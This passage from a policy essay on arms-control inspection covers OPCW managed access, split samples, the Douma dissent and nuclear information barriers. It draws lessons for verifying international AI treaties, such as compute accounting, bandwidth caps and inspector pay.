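Despite UNMOVIC's better record, the Council closed it in 2007. Findlay (2004), in *Preserving UNMOVIC*, had already found it in limbo a year after the invasion, training new inspectors and trying to monitor Iraq from a distance. UNMOVIC's own account concludes that an inspectorate must both be completely independent and look independent. Inspectors are hardly neutral judges of their own profession, but the account also offers evidence that inspections worked. Iraq stopped some forbidden missile projects once monitoring was fully running, and resumed work on banned missiles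 only between 1999 and 2002, while the inspectors were away.

### Looking without seeing everything

UNMOVIC's independence made it a less likely channel for spies, but even an honest inspector may notice a trade secret. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. The convention addresses this risk through *managed access*, a set of inspection rules that let the host shield secrets while still answering the inspector's question.

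In a challenge inspection, the host may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking for banned chemicals. It may also limit how many rooms inspectors can enter, but they choose which ones at random. If the host denies access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern another way.

Suppose a building has 50 rooms and inspectors may enter ten. If five rooms contain evidence of a weapons programme, the inspectors have about a 69% chance of entering at least one of them. If the host has moved all the evidence into one room, the chance falls to 20%. Managed access is therefore better at detecting large operations than small ones, and its effectiveness depends heavily on how long the host has to hide evidence.

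Hosts can also restrict inspections too much. American law forbids sending chemical samples taken in the United States abroad for analysis. This protects American companies, but it means other states must rely on tests in American laboratories.

The OPCW approves laboratories only if they pass regular tests on samples whose contents it knows. For a disputed case, its staff divide the sample, seal the parts and send them to at least two approved laboratories in different countries. They add control samples, some clean and some containing known chemicals, without telling the laboratories which are which. To avoid detection, a laboratory that invented a result to please its government would have to guess correctly about the controls, and the other laboratories would have to report the same false result.

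The method had a public test in 2018, after a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Four laboratories supported Britain's identification of the chemical. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then announced that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating agent. The OPCW replied that the chemical Lavrov was referring to came from a control sample its own staff had prepared. Russia could base an accusation on this safeguard against bad laboratories because few people knew how it worked.

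Splitting samples also can't correct a mistake made before the split. If someone contaminates or swaps the sample on the way to The Hague, every laboratory will analyse the same wrong material and agree. The OPCW therefore keeps a record of everyone who has handled a sample, and readers of its reports have to trust that record.

### The inspectors who disagreed about Douma

Laboratory results are only part of an investigation, and inspectors may disagree about the rest. On 7 April 2018 an attack in Douma, a Syrian town under siege by the government, killed more than 40 people. The United States, Britain and France blamed Syria and bombed it a week later, before OPCW inspectors reached the site. The OPCW's fact-finding team had no mandate to identify the attackers. In March 2019 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon.

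Two months later, someone leaked an engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector who had worked on the case in Syria. Henderson thought the two chlorine cylinders were more likely placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which would suggest that Syria's opponents had staged the attack. The official report had not mentioned his assessment. Another leak showed that a second inspector had complained in 2018 that edits to an interim report misrepresented the evidence.

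A 2020 OPCW inquiry focused on the breach of confidentiality. The OPCW said both men had played limited roles and had not seen much of the later evidence. Henderson disputed this account of his role. Russia and Syria used the dispute to dismiss the OPCW, while many Western commentators treated the dissenters as tools of Russia. Neither response gave ordinary readers any information about the cylinders.

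In 2023 a separate OPCW team, this time with a mandate to name those responsible, found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders and that the gas had killed 43 people. The team considered the theory that the attack was staged and rejected it, explaining its reasons at length. The case that Syria was responsible is now much stronger than the case that it was not.

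The OPCW would still have done better to publish the disagreement in 2019, with Henderson's calculations beside the arguments of the experts who disagreed. Instead, readers learned of it from a leak, which made an ordinary technical dispute look like a cover-up. AI evaluators should therefore have the right to publish a dissent, and the rest of the team should have to answer it in the same report. Some dissents will be wrong, and governments will exploit them, but they will exploit leaked dissents too. If readers know that dissents are always published, they can also infer from a report without one that no evaluator chose to dissent.

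### A machine that both sides trust

Inspectors of nuclear warheads have to measure an object they aren't allowed to know much about, and a second laboratory can't solve that problem. The host fears that the measuring device will record secrets, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it. If each side brought its own device, neither would believe the other's reading, so they have to agree on a single device. The zero-knowledge test with preloaded neutron detectors avoids measuring the secret, but most research has gone into a simpler method.

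An *information barrier* is a layer of hardware and software around the detector. The detector takes a full measurement, and the barrier checks it against an agreed rule, for example that the object contains plutonium with the mix of isotopes found in weapons. The barrier shows the inspector only the result, usually as a green or red light, and then erases the measurement.

The inspector must now trust the barrier, because a rigged one could show green for an empty box. The inspector can't take the device home afterwards to check it, because it may still hold traces of the secret. Random selection helps. Suppose the host builds ten identical devices to a design that both sides have studied. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes five others home to dismantle. If the host has rigged one device, there is a 10% chance that it is used for the measurement, a 50% chance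 that the inspector finds it, and a 40% chance that it is neither used nor dismantled. Rigging more devices makes discovery more likely, and rigging all ten makes it certain, as long as the inspector can recognise a rigged device.

That condition is hard to meet with modern electronics. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser (2019) therefore built a prototype around a 1970s processor, the kind used in the Apple II. The processor has only a few thousand transistors, so experts can examine it under a microscope, and no chipmaker at the time would have thought to sabotage a future warhead inspection.

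Britain and Norway began testing such ideas together in 2007. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, they swapped roles. Norwegians played a state with nuclear weapons, and Britons played inspectors from a state without them. They followed a mock weapon, which contained a radioactive source but no bomb material, through a simulated dismantlement. Engineers from the two countries also built an information barrier together.

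In the trials, inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons could follow the process and gain some confidence in it without learning how to build a bomb. But they still had no fully convincing way to show that a device was sound after the host had held it, and no sure way to know that the object at the start of the process was a real weapon. The exercises were probably also easier than a real inspection would be, because Britain and Norway are allies, and people who expect honesty from each other may accept a seal or a reading that a rival would question.

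### Powers to watch and powers to answer back

Most of these safeguards protect the host's secrets, but a state may also want to dispute what inspectors conclude about it. In 2026 a team at an AI safety hackathon coded 128 arms-control agreements from the Uppsala database for the power to monitor, the burden of complying, and the power to contest a finding. Agreements that gave inspectors more power to monitor tended to put heavier burdens on states, but the power to contest lagged behind both. Agreements between two states had more inspection and heavier duties, while those with many members had weaker inspection powers but more consultation.

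The team worries that an AI treaty with many members would give most states a seat and a way to complain, while a few with large computing resources decided what counts as compliance. Its main example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which subjects states without nuclear weapons to inspection but exempts the five recognised nuclear powers from the same duty. Counting a treaty's clauses misses this kind of unfairness, because a clause doesn't show whom it burdens in practice or whether states use the rights it grants.

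Iran's use of its right to object shows that giving states more power to contest inspections isn't always better. The IAEA's 1961 rules let a state that disagrees with an inspection report send its own report to the Board. The inspectors only have to answer it, and it may expose a mistake. But a right to reject inspectors or delay a visit can stop them from finding anything. An AI treaty should therefore let states answer findings freely but limit the rights they can use before an inspection.

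Iraq's case suggests a further reason for generosity. After 1995 UNSCOM increasingly expected Iraq to prove that it had no weapons left, and UNMOVIC acknowledged in its account that proving a negative can be impossible. A state has little reason to cooperate if nothing it does can clear it.

### What AI inspectors could borrow

AI verification can partly avoid that trap, because computing power is easier to count than germs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes *compute accounting*, in which a data centre accounts for so much of its chips' time that too little is left for a violation. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm how 6.5 million of these were used, the remaining 0.7 million are too few for a forbidden run that needs 5 million. Over eight months, however,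 the unexplained hours would add up to 5.6 million, so inspectors have to keep a running total. The total also has to include every site, since a state could spread one run across many.

Managed access also applies to AI verification. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could count chips and install cameras now, without any new technology, if states let them in. They are also hopeful about limiting bandwidth between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal connections but only a slow link to the outside. That link could carry the text users send and receive, but not the much larger flow of data needed to train a model across many groups. An inspector can check the cables without reading any of the host's code.

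Split samples should work even better with digital records than with chemicals, since every team can have an identical copy. But perfect copies also make leaks worse, because an inspector who leaves with a model's weights has taken the entire model, while one who glimpses a warhead remembers only a little of it. Repeat tests should therefore take place inside the jointly overseen data centre described earlier, and only the verdicts should leave it.

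An information barrier needs a question with an agreed yes-or-no answer, and the comparison with older weapons is weakest on this point. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that sarin has no civilian use, while one cluster of chips can train either a medical model or a cyberweapon. A barrier can show that a run stayed under a cap on computation, but there is no agreed rule for showing that a model is safe. Rules for AI inspections would also go out of date quickly. The OPCW still works largely with procedures from 1997, but AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months, so a device that took ten years to design and approve might measure something that no longer mattered.

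An AI treaty could adopt, almost unchanged, the old ban on interfering with other states' satellites and similar means of surveillance. All ten such clauses in the Uppsala data come from bilateral treaties, as do all seven bans on concealment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would extend such protection to an AI treaty with many members. They also want unusual computing activity to trigger inspections automatically, so that nobody has to accuse a powerful state. This would avoid the problem with challenge inspections for chemical weapons, which no state has requested, though a state that knew the threshold could stay just below it.

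Staffing may be the hardest part. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits most staff to seven years, which helps keep inspectors from growing too close to their hosts but forces out experienced staff. A new AI inspectorate that couldn't match the companies' pay might accept experts on loan from governments, as UNSCOM did, or from the companies themselves. Paying 100 inspectors $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, which is little compared with what the companies spend on data centres, and would let the inspectorate choose people who owed nothing to the states and companies they inspected.
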